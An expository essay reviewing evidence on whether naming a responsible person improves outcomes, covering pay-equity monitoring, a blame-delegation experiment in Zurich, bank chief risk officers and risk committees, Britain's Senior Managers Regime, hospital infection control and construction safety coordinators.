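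In the summer of 2004, Castilla presented the results to the chief executive and eight other executives and human resources staff, and the company changed its procedures that November. It made a committee responsible for monitoring whether raises depended only on performance. The heads of work units, who set the raises, had to justify each amount on a form, and top executives had to make sure they followed the procedure. The committee also reported each year on the raises in every division and unit. Executives could see the whole company's figures, and unit heads could compare their unit with others in the same division.

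The table shows how far each group's salary fell below that of a comparable US-born white man who had earned the same salary the year before. The first pair of columns covers 3,193 employees who were at the company throughout, and the second pair covers employees whose managers were there throughout.

| Group | Same employees, 1996–2003 | Same employees, 2005–2009 | Same managers, 1996–2003 | Same managers, 2005–2009 |
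|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| African Americans | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Hispanics | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Born outside the US | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

All the earlier gaps are statistically significant and none of the later ones is. (Asian Americans had no detectable gap in either period.) The yearly differences are small, but they accumulate, because about 79 percent of one year's gap carries over into the next year's salary. For women in the first column, the gap would eventually reach:

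0.004 / (1 − 0.794) = 0.019, or about 2 percent of salary

In the second pair of columns, which covers managers who stayed through the change, the estimated gaps for African Americans and foreign-born employees got larger but lost their statistical significance because the later estimates are so imprecise. The standard error for African Americans, for example, went from 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this comparison about whether the same managers began to behave differently. A joint test on the whole workforce is better evidence, since it rejects the hypothesis that the gaps were the same before and after 2004.

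Managers don't appear to have moved the bias into the ratings, whose distribution did not change significantly for any group. But the company introduced the justification forms and the pay reports at the same time and put one committee at the center of both. A unit head might have set fairer raises because of the form, or because the reports showed what other units were paying. The executives had also just learned that their company was underpaying women and minorities, and the study had no comparison company. Castilla's study is good evidence that the package helped, but much weaker evidence about which part helped.

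According to Quartz, Castilla's explanation is that managers weigh their decisions more carefully when they know a specific person or group will check them. The same article describes a company that gave bonuses to whoever asked for them, and women asked much less often than men. The difference between men and women disappeared once the company paid every earned bonus automatically. When a formula can determine who has earned a bonus, automating the decision may work as well as monitoring it.

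### Delegating the blame

Executives might also give someone a responsibility so that person takes the blame instead of them. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a firm that supplied temporary executives to companies in trouble. The firm advertised that these executives could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

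To test this, they put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave 9 each to the dictator and the delegate and 1 to each receiver. The dictator could choose the division or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse. One receiver, drawn at random, could then pay one point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

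| What happened | Points taken from dictator | Points taken from delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose unfairly | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose unfairly | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegate chose fairly | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dictator chose fairly | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating cut the punishment dictators received for the same unfair division by more than two-thirds. Dictators behaved as if they expected this. When the receivers could punish, 56 percent of dictators delegated, compared with only 17 percent when the receivers could not.

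Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Forty percent of the delegates chose unfairly, so a dictator's average earnings were approximately:

choosing unfairly: 9 − 4.27 = 4.73

choosing fairly: 5 − 0.19 = 4.81

delegating: 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93

The delegate gained little by choosing unfairly. After the punishment, an unfair choice left the delegate with 5.04 points and the dictator with 7.69, while a fair choice left the delegate with 4.80.

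Receivers did not excuse dictators completely, and they were less forgiving when the dictator delegated to a computerized die instead of a person. If the die produced the unfair division, they took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when the dictator chose it directly. In another version, students played ten rounds with changing partners. The receivers kept punishing mainly the delegates throughout, and delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

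Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the probability of the bad result. Before anyone moved, that probability was 39 percent, going by what the players actually did. Delegating raised it to 40 percent, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100. So:

dictator's share of responsibility = (0.40 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.02

The measure assigns the other 98 percent of the responsibility to the delegate. It explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure based on how unequal the result was and 29 percent for one based on the players' intentions. But it underestimates the punishment of dictators, who received about a quarter of the total when a delegate chose unfairly.

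The formula also implies that shifting the blame should fail when everyone expects the delegate to choose unfairly. Suppose everyone knew that delegates chose unfairly 90 percent of the time, and dictators behaved as before. The probability at the start would be 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.90 = 0.67, and the dictator's share would rise to (0.90 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 70 percent. Similarly, an executive should have trouble blaming an officer whom everyone expected to say yes.

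Other experiments support this. Bartling and Fischbacher discuss one by Lucas Coffman, in which players who took money through an intermediary received less punishment than those who kept it directly, even though the intermediary then had nothing to share. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber found that delegation led to more unfair results. The Zurich experiment did not find this effect. When punishment was available, 38 percent of groups ended up with the unfair division if dictators had to choose themselves, and 39 percent did if dictators could delegate.

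These experiments are all small games between strangers. A real officer may be able to refuse the job, resign or produce emails as evidence, and outsiders usually know something about who was in charge. On the other hand, the receivers in the Zurich experiment knew exactly who had decided what and still punished the dictators only lightly, and the public rarely has such a clear view of a company.

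### When the appointment should matter

Together, these mechanisms imply that naming someone will change other people's decisions if, before deciding, those people expect the named person to question them, and if that person has the time and knowledge to judge their answers. This fits the earlier finding that performance ratings worked better at companies with a diversity manager, who could ask about the ratings.

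Appointing an officer should have little effect if the officer hears about decisions afterward, because by then colleagues have a choice to defend. It should also have little effect if someone already had the job, because responsibility wasn't diffuse to begin with. Both conditions fit the universities that added a vice president for diversity to an existing equal opportunity office and left hiring to the departments. An appointment could even do harm if colleagues police their own conduct less once the organization has appointed someone to do it, an effect called organizational licensing.

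The officer is most likely to become a scapegoat when an executive benefits from the risky choice, hands the officer the formal decision and can count on outsiders to blame whoever signed it. This can happen even to an officer with real power, since the delegates in Zurich had complete control over the division. After the appointment, the organization may go on making about the same choices as before, with a different person answering for the bad ones.

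## What happened when banks had to name people responsible for risk?

Frank Dobbin, a co-author of many of the diversity studies, has also studied banks' appointment of chief risk officers, which seems to have backfired. In the early 2000s, after a series of scandals, new federal rules pushed American banks to control their risks better. Many responded by promoting a risk expert to chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, linked these appointments to larger holdings of the kinds of derivatives that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

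### Risk officers and risky derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat, an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. The older kinds, futures and forwards, fix a price today for a later trade. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a set price, a swap exchanges one stream of payments for another, and a credit derivative pays out if a borrower defaults. Banks often trade these newer kinds "over the counter", directly with each other rather than through an exchange. The other party may then fail to pay, and the bank may not be able to exit the contract at the price it expected.

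The researchers examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, Kim Pernell's employer at the time, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards.

That contrast makes it less likely that banks appointed risk officers simply because all of their trading was growing, since we would then expect holdings of the older derivatives to rise too. But a bank that planned to move into credit derivatives in particular might well have hired an expert first, and the contrast doesn't rule that out.

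Examples from individual banks add little to the argument. Credit derivatives grew enormously at JPMorgan after it promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and at Bank of America and Wells Fargo after they did the same, but the whole market was booming in those years. Derivative holdings are also an imperfect measure of risk, because banks can use derivatives to reduce it. For example, a bank with long-term fixed-rate loans can use a swap to protect itself against rising interest rates.

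### Why would a risk officer increase risk?

Pernell and her co-authors propose two causes. The first is that the officers no longer saw making the bank safer as their main job. Banks had hired risk managers in the 1980s to deal with repeated crises, and these managers lost influence when the economy boomed in the 1990s. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that they "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits. On this view, a bank that stayed well inside its risk limits was wasting an opportunity, and derivatives were a tool for getting closer to the limit.

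The officers described their new goal as maximizing risk-adjusted returns. A risk-adjusted return is usually a business's expected profit divided by the capital the bank needs to cover its losses in a bad year. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, explains that banks estimate this "economic capital" statistically, for example as the loss they would exceed in only 1 percent of years.

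Suppose a bank compares a group of loans with a derivatives trade:

loans: $10 million profit / $100 million capital = 10 percent

derivatives: $9 million profit / $50 million capital = 18 percent

An officer who maximizes this ratio will favor the derivatives. The bank could even make the trade twice, using the same $100 million of capital and earning $18 million instead of $10 million. Now suppose the trade also has a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing $1 billion, which the profit figure leaves out. A measure based on the 1-in-100 loss doesn't register this either, because the disaster is too rare. Over the long run, it costs an average of $5 million a year:

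derivatives, counting the disaster: ($9 million − $5 million) / $50 million = 8 percent

The derivatives now look worse than the loans, and the bank may not survive the year of the disaster. So an officer could do the job exactly as defined and still leave the bank more exposed to disaster.

The second proposed cause is organizational licensing. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's tendency to behave a little worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous. Pernell and her co-authors apply the idea to organizations. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, its trading desk managers may have felt that someone else was handling the problem and policed their own trades less. A manager who used to turn down a trade as reckless might now approve it, assuming the risk office would object if anything was wrong.

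This result is a problem for the theory behind assigned responsibility, which is that naming someone fixes the neglect that occurs when a task belongs to everyone. With licensing, naming someone causes neglect because everyone else stops doing their part. The appointment then helps only if the officer contributes more than colleagues stop contributing, and one officer has to make up for many traders.

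The data on holdings can't separate the two causes very well, because either would increase holdings of risky derivatives after the appointment. Holdings of futures and forwards didn't rise, which fits the first explanation slightly better. Officers had a particular reason to promote the newer products, while a general loss of caution might have affected everything the desks traded. But traders who became less careful would probably also have chosen the most profitable new products. A better test would compare what traders did under officers who wanted to maximize returns with what they did under officers who wanted to prevent disasters.

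The two explanations call for different remedies. If the officer's agenda was the problem, the bank should give the officer a different goal. If licensing was the problem, even a very cautious officer might not help unless the trading desks also stayed accountable for their own risks.

Chief executives and fund managers also had a say in how much risk banks took, and *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016) considers them alongside risk officers. Fund managers spread their clients' money across many companies, so one bank's failure costs them relatively little. Because the government insures deposits, shareholders also keep the gains from a gamble that succeeds but don't bear all the losses from one that fails. These shareholders can replace the chief executive, so a risk officer who reports to the chief executive is under pressure to find reasons to approve risks.

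Pernell points out that the explanation has to account for Canada, where many banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into far less trouble with derivatives. She suggests that Canadian officers may have had a different agenda, or that chief executives and institutional investors may have kept them under better control. If either is right, appointing a chief risk officer doesn't cause the harm on its own.

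### Did officers with more standing do better?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about risk officers at American banks in almost the same years. They studied 72 publicly listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They examined both whether a bank had a risk officer and how important that officer was within the bank.

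To measure this, they recorded six facts about each bank's risk management from its annual filings from 1994 to 2009. The table shows the averages.

| What they recorded | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has an officer in charge of risk across the whole bank | 80.6% |
| That officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| That officer is among the bank's five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
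| The officer's pay, excluding stock and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| The board's risk committee met more often than the average bank's | 43.9% |

They combined the six measures into one index with principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose the weights themselves. But the index can't show whether the officer's pay, the officer's rank or the board's experience made the difference.

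Pay is a clever measure of influence, but banks only have to disclose it for their five highest-paid executives. When the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth. When a bank had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay if it was available. So the index is partly based on the pay of people who had no responsibility for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli report that the results get stronger when they give these banks a zero instead.

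The study's main outcome was tail risk, meaning the average fall in a bank's stock price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. It averaged 4.7 percent. A one standard deviation rise in the index (a typical difference between banks) went with 5.4 percent lower tail risk the following year. Comparing each bank only with itself over time gave a difference of 13.2 percent, which would reduce the average fall on those days from 4.7 to about 4.1 percent.

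Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was also 10.6 percent lower for each standard deviation of the index. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the sizes of these crisis estimates too seriously, because they come from comparing different banks with each other. They initially found that banks with a higher index also held fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once they accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more.

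A cautious bank might both avoid risk and pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered the worst falls in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Their appetite for risk seems to have lasted despite the crisis.

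Comparing each bank with itself removes the influence of a lasting culture, but a bank that became more careful might have sold its riskiest assets and promoted its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by using changes in other banks' risk management to predict changes in each bank's own. That works only if other banks' risk management affects a bank solely through its own risk management, which is doubtful because banks lend to and trade with each other. Ellul and Yerramilli call it "very difficult" to separate the two explanations, and believe both are at work.

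### Can both studies be right?

Differences in risk officers' power can't fully explain why the two studies reached different results. Pernell describes banks moving their risk experts into the top executive ranks and giving them much more power, changes that count as stronger risk management in Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

The studies measured different outcomes, which helps reconcile their findings. A bank could hold more derivatives and still have fewer days when its stock fell sharply if it managed them well. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant relationship between a bank's risk management index before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it. They also found that banks with large derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management the following year, the reverse of the order Pernell and her co-authors propose. Some of the link between officers and derivatives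 may therefore come from banks hiring officers because they already held a lot of derivatives.

A bank also scores higher on the index if it has a board committee that meets often and includes a member who knows banking. Such a committee can question the risk officer as well as the traders. Other research on the crisis suggests that the reporting line matters. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but having a risk committee made no difference. An officer who reports to the board has some protection from a chief executive who wants more risk.

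Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks in which institutional investors owned more of the stock had higher tail risk, which partly supports the concern about fund managers. But they found no relationship between tail risk and how strongly the chief executive's pay rewarded volatile stock returns. Banks with that kind of pay tended to have stronger risk management, perhaps because their boards were trying to restrain the risk-taking that the pay encouraged.

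### When the law required a risk officer

After the crisis, Congress assumed that better oversight inside banks would make them safer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board. Federal Reserve rules under the Act also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer, who had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. The larger banks had until January 2015 to comply and the smaller ones until July of that year. (In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.)

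This gave researchers something close to an experiment, because some banks had to make an appointment they had not chosen to make. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared the banks that the law forced to act with banks of similar size that had a committee or an officer already. The estimated effect is:

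(change in risk at the forced banks) − (change in risk at the other banks)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, does not affect the result of this calculation. The researchers left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's daily stock returns.

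| | Risk committee | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Banks the law forced to act | 14 | 4 |
| Comparison banks | 38 | 19 |
| Effect on volatility | none detected | +23% |
| Effect on volatility without 2008 and 2009 | none detected | none detected |
| Effect on derivatives trading | none detected | none detected |

Risk fell at both groups of banks after the law passed, but the banks that had to set up a committee did not improve more than the others. The 23 percent increase after banks appointed a chief risk officer is based on only four banks and disappears when the crisis years are excluded.

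A simple example shows how the crisis could produce such a result. Suppose volatility before the law averaged 3.0 percent at the comparison banks, because the crisis hit them harder, and 2.6 percent at the forced banks. If it then fell to 1.7 percent at both, the estimate would be:

(1.7 − 2.6) − (1.7 − 3.0) = +0.4 percentage points

That is the size of the actual estimate, even though the officers in this example had no effect. Risk fell more at the comparison banks only because it started from a higher level. In the real data, risk also rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had an officer or a committee.

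The second method compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $11 billion in assets should be much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a committee. The researchers used banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and found no significant difference in risk at the threshold.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues could not make the same comparison for chief risk officers, because only two usable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion in assets and only one had between $50 billion and $70 billion. They acknowledge this in a 2023 summary of the published version. The working paper's abstract nevertheless reports that neither committees nor officers affected risk near the thresholds. The published version concludes more carefully that there is no evidence of a causal effect from either. This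 result is reasonably informative about committees but provides very little evidence about officers.

The researchers' definition of a chief risk officer further weakens the comparison. They required the word "risk" in the title, so a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer didn't count. Ellul and Yerramilli accepted such people if they were responsible for the whole bank, and by their count every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. Some of the four banks counted as appointing an officer after the law may just have changed the title of someone already doing the work, as universities may have done when they created chief diversity officers.

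The average number of times a bank used the word "risk" in its annual filing almost doubled, from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The increase was about the same whether or not the law had forced the bank to act.

### Committees that banks chose for themselves

Appointing people to oversee risk may reduce it when banks do so voluntarily but not when they are required to. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes banks that set up a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act from those that did so because of it. The banks forced to set one up showed no reduction in risk. The earlier adopters had lower risk by some measures, especially when more of the committee's members had relevant expertise.

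Even banks that set up a committee voluntarily saw mixed results. Their losses on their worst days became less severe, but their stock became more volatile overall. Banks whose committee members had more expertise had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. But a bank that voluntarily recruits risk experts to its board is probably becoming more careful in other ways too, so the committee may not explain all of the improvement. Large banks that already had a committee in 2006 did no better in the financial crisis than those without one.

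Stulz and his co-authors also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, which gives a rare look at what these committees do. The chairs dealt regularly with the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, and they wanted to hear about problems early. This suggests that the arrangement wasn't only for show. However, the chairs were describing their own work, and they reported few disagreements with management over risk policy, which may mean that management was sensible or that the committees were easy to satisfy.

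The chairs estimated that their committees spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections and responding to earlier ones. A requirement can also fail in this way, when committee members work hard but spend much of their effort showing the regulator that they are doing their job, which leaves less time to look for the next problem.

### Making senior managers personally liable

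Britain took another approach after the crisis. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the resulting Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve the people who fill the most senior posts. Each has a "statement of responsibilities" that sets out what they are answerable for. The bank must also keep a map of these responsibilities so regulators can see whether any important area has no one responsible for it.

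If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up which manager was responsible for that area and penalize that manager, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A careful manager should therefore not be penalized just because a breach occurred.

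The regime deals with two problems that a single risk officer can create. Heads of business areas have their own statements, so they can't easily assume that risk belongs to the risk office. Managers who delegate a task must also choose a suitable person and supervise the work, which makes it harder to shift blame the way dictators did in the Zurich experiment.

Evidence about its effects is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group. Better records of managers' decisions wouldn't show that the decisions had improved, since managers may keep them only to defend themselves.

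Regulators have rarely fined anyone under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much.

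Few penalties could mean that the threat of them works or that managers have little to fear, and we can't tell which from the number of fines alone. As a named person under the regime, Abarca had to do more than pass on a supplier's assurances, but the system's failure was not enough by itself to justify the fine.

Firms have complained mostly about the paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the administrative burden. Firms would have more time to seek approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and would not have to submit a new statement after every small change. The proposals would keep the named responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps.

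### Which appointments helped?

The banks' experience suggests that an officer's goal matters at least as much as the officer's authority. Weber's account implies that an officer without power will achieve little, and the better results at banks with high-ranking officers fit that. But if Pernell and her co-authors are right, giving more power to an officer with the wrong goal makes matters worse. A diversity manager who wants more women in management and a risk officer who wants higher returns may both be very effective, but only the diversity manager is pursuing the goal the appointment was meant to serve.

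A risk officer's methods can also determine which dangers the bank notices. Mikes studied two banks in depth and held 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. At some banks, risk staff tried to measure more and more kinds of risk and combine them into a single figure. At others, they distrusted such figures outside a limited area and used scenarios and their own experience to warn executives about dangers that nobody could measure.

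The first group found it easier to establish themselves as independent experts, because nobody else could do their calculations, but they had less to contribute on large strategic uncertainties. The second group worked closely with the business and had more influence on those questions, but their position was less distinct. A bank may therefore have trouble getting both independence and good judgment from the same office.

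Having a risk committee and a chief risk officer doesn't guarantee safety either. JPMorgan had both when one of its London offices lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). One loss doesn't prove that they were useless, since they may have prevented others. But a risk officer can't watch every trade, so it matters a lot whether traders and their managers still feel responsible for what they buy.

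No study has varied these features one at a time. The best-supported finding is that requiring a bank to have a risk committee does not, on average, make it noticeably safer. The evidence for experienced directors and a high-ranking officer is correlational, and the argument against officers who pursue returns relies partly on an interpretation of the profession's history. Still, a bank that wants to avoid disaster has good reason to judge its risk officer on something other than profit, let the officer go directly to a board that understands risk, and keep the heads of its trading desks responsible for their own losses.

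## Does assigned responsibility improve safety and legal compliance?

Risk at a bank is hard to see until something goes wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether a risk officer helps. Infections, injuries and toxic emissions are easier to count, so they are a more direct test of whether making someone responsible prevents harm.

### Infection control in hospitals

During the 1960s, American hospitals organized programs to track and prevent the infections that patients caught on their wards. It was unclear whether these programs worked, so in the early 1970s the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) started the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC. ("Nosocomial" means acquired in a hospital.)

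The researchers used a questionnaire to sort hospitals into 16 groups by how much tracking and control they reported. According to *Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981), they then estimated infection rates at 338 hospitals from the records of 339,044 randomly chosen patients. Some of these patients were admitted in 1970 and others in 1975–76, which let the researchers see how rates had changed as the programs spread.

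The researchers did not rely on the hospitals' own infection counts. A hospital that looks harder for infections will find more of them, so those counts could have made the best programs appear to have the highest infection rates.

Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) reported in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* that the most effective programs reduced infection rates by 32 percent. These programs had organized surveillance and control, a trained infection-control physician, an infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, and a system for telling surgeons about infection rates. At hospitals without an effective program, the rate rose by 18 percent between 1970 and 1976.

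SENIC's staffing ratio is useful because it ties results to the amount of staff time assigned to the work. Most research on assigned responsibility records only whether an organization has an officer. By SENIC's ratio, a 500-bed hospital with one infection-control nurse has filled the role but has only half the infection-control nurses it needs.

But the 32 percent is for the whole program, and nobody knows how much of it came from the staff. The nurses did much of the tracking, so a hospital that hired enough of them usually also got better data. *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries* describes the work as finding infections during ward rounds, analyzing the rates and using them in decisions. Nurses would have little to act on without this data, which might not exist if they weren't there to collect it.

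Few hospitals had the whole package, either. CDC's *Surveillance, Prevention, and Control of Nosocomial Infections* puts the share with programs effective against all four main types of infection at 0.2 percent in the mid-1970s. In a sample of 338 that mirrored the country, that would be:

338 × 0.002 = 0.7 hospitals

The sampling method may have brought in a few more, but the 32 percent probably comes mostly from adding up separate estimates for each type of infection. The components that mattered also differed by infection type. Hospitals chose their own programs, so those that hired more nurses may have been more careful in other ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

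Unlike the other three types, preventing surgical wound infections also required reporting infection rates to surgeons. An infection-control nurse doesn't perform operations and can't order surgeons to operate differently, but can show them how often their patients get infected, which gives surgeons a reason to change how they operate.

Later CDC work treats staff as one of several requirements. *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections* (Gaynes, Richards and colleagues, 2001) lists enough trained professionals, standard definitions, rates that hospitals can compare, and a link between the rates and prevention. It also lists voluntary participation and confidentiality. Hospitals presumably report more honestly when the numbers won't be used to punish them.

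In 1976 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require an infection-control program. By 1983 hospitals were doing considerably more to track and control infections, but the share they prevented had risen only from 6 to 9 percent, according to *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985). Effective programs against surgical wound infections had not become more common. CDC attributes the shortfall to programs that lacked components such as enough nurses, a trained physician or reports to surgeons.

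That resembles the experience of banks forced to set up risk committees, where the requirement produced the structure without the benefit. Cost doesn't seem to be a good excuse for the hospitals. CDC cites an estimate that programs for the whole country would cost $243 million, against $4 billion for the infections themselves:

$243 million / $4 billion = 6 percent

A program would therefore pay for itself by preventing about 6 percent of infections, and the best ones prevented five times as many.

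### Safety coordinators in British construction

Construction is one of Britain's most dangerous industries. In 2002–03 it accounted for 71 deaths, almost a third of all workplace deaths, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving health and safety in the construction industry* (2004). Many of the dangers come from the design. If an architect puts heating equipment on a roof with no safe way up, the contractor has to manage a danger that a different design would have avoided.

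Britain's 1994 construction rules gave safety duties to clients (whoever pays for the building work) and designers as well as to contractors. They also created the role of planning supervisor to coordinate safety before building began. Ten years later, the National Audit Office found that many designers still didn't know their responsibilities, and some believed they had none.

The magazine Building's *They don't plan and they don't supervise* describes a planning supervision section that Brian Jefferson, an architect, set up for the City of Sunderland and came to regard as a waste of time. His staff had no power to demand information. They also charged other council departments for their work, which gave those departments a reason to avoid using them properly. They printed reams of safety plans that Jefferson considered formulaic and ineffective.

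Building reported at the time that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, was considering giving the planning supervisor's job to a lead designer. Instead, the 2007 rules replaced the planning supervisor with a coordinator who advised the client, helped designers and contractors share information, and compiled the project's safety file.

HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* used surveys and interviews from across the industry. Companies preferred the 2007 rules to the old ones, but the coordinator role had many of the same problems as the planning supervisor role. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014), a cost-benefit assessment of changing the rules again, explains that clients often appointed coordinators so late that there was little left for them to do. Project teams saw coordinators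 as a source of paperwork.

Even a diligent coordinator who arrives after the main design decisions would produce a lot of paperwork. By then, the coordinator can't do much about the position of the roof equipment, but can still write a document warning about it. The document also helps the client show that it has complied with the law.

Clients also had power over coordinators because they hired them. *Recession has made CDM clients king* (2012), a summary of the evaluation by the consultancy RHSS Ltd, mentions projects that started without a coordinator or without the required planning. A coordinator who objects too strongly may not get the next job. Similarly, a risk officer who reports to the chief executive has reasons to approve risks.

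### Moving the duty to the designer

In 2015 HSE abolished the coordinator and gave the job to a "principal designer", a designer with control over the project before construction starts. HSE's *Consultation on replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* (2014) gives the principal designer's "control and influence over the design" as the fundamental difference between the two roles. HSE wanted coordination to be a normal part of running a project instead of an "add-on" that clients bought from outside.

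HSE also had a financial reason. The government was trying to cut regulation, and HSE estimated that combining the jobs would save £578 of the typical £3,150 cost of a coordinator, or about £23 million a year. HSE based its judgment that coordinators added little value on surveys, interviews and industry discussions, rather than on a comparison of accidents on projects with good and bad coordinators. According to the law firm Nabarro's *The end of an independent CDM coordinator*, 52 percent of respondents to the consultation supported the replacement, even though more than 500 of the 1,427 responses came from coordinators.

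The savings depended on designers doing the work. HSE assumed that 60 percent of the larger commercial projects that followed the rules would keep the job within the existing team in the first year, and that 80 percent would do so from the third year on.

That now looks optimistic. Two years after the change, Construction Management published a survey of 310 people in which only about a quarter thought principal designers were following the new rules. Safety advisers working for the design team, many of them former coordinators, were the most likely to be doing the principal designer's job. The survey may exaggerate the failure, because most respondents worked in safety, some had lost a role to the reform, and only 18 were designers.

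*HSE's Research Paper on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* (Desbordes and Moore, 2023) reports a similar problem in a larger 2023 study for HSE, which had 849 respondents. More of the organizations acting as principal designer did health and safety work than design work. Clients had appointed 62 percent of principal designers by the concept design stage, but they appointed 27 percent later, after many of the important decisions had been made.

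On the positive side, nearly three-quarters of respondents in the same study agreed that the principal designer understood the oversight role and made safety an integral part of design. Sixty-nine percent said the principal designer worked with other designers to reduce risks, but only 38 percent said this about the designers of temporary works, such as scaffolding. HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* describes compliance with the role's legal functions as "variable".

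Many architects apparently didn't want to be the principal designer. *Navigating the Building Safety Act's position of Principal Designer*, by the consultancy HKA, quotes the 2023 study's finding that designers saw safety as the contractor's responsibility. The law had moved the duty to whoever controls the design, but many clients then appointed a principal designer who didn't control it.

HSE has since reviewed the 2015 rules for a second time and concluded that they remain "fit for purpose", according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*. It also found that the duties had helped coordination. But Gooding's *CDM a decade on* reports that the review still found late appointments, poorly qualified people selling the service cheaply after short courses, and clients who wrongly believed they could hand over all responsibility for safety. A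 client can appoint someone to help but remains legally responsible, as the lawyer Emma Evans explains in *CDM 2015 review*.

### Did construction get safer?

We can't tell from accident figures which role worked. Construction worker deaths in Great Britain fell by about half, from 105 in 2000–01, the most in over a decade, to an average of 53 a year between 2007 and 2012. This happened while planning supervisors and coordinators were in place, even though HSE thought neither role had worked well. HSE gives some of the credit to large companies, which improved their management of safety after the government summoned the industry to a summit in 2001.

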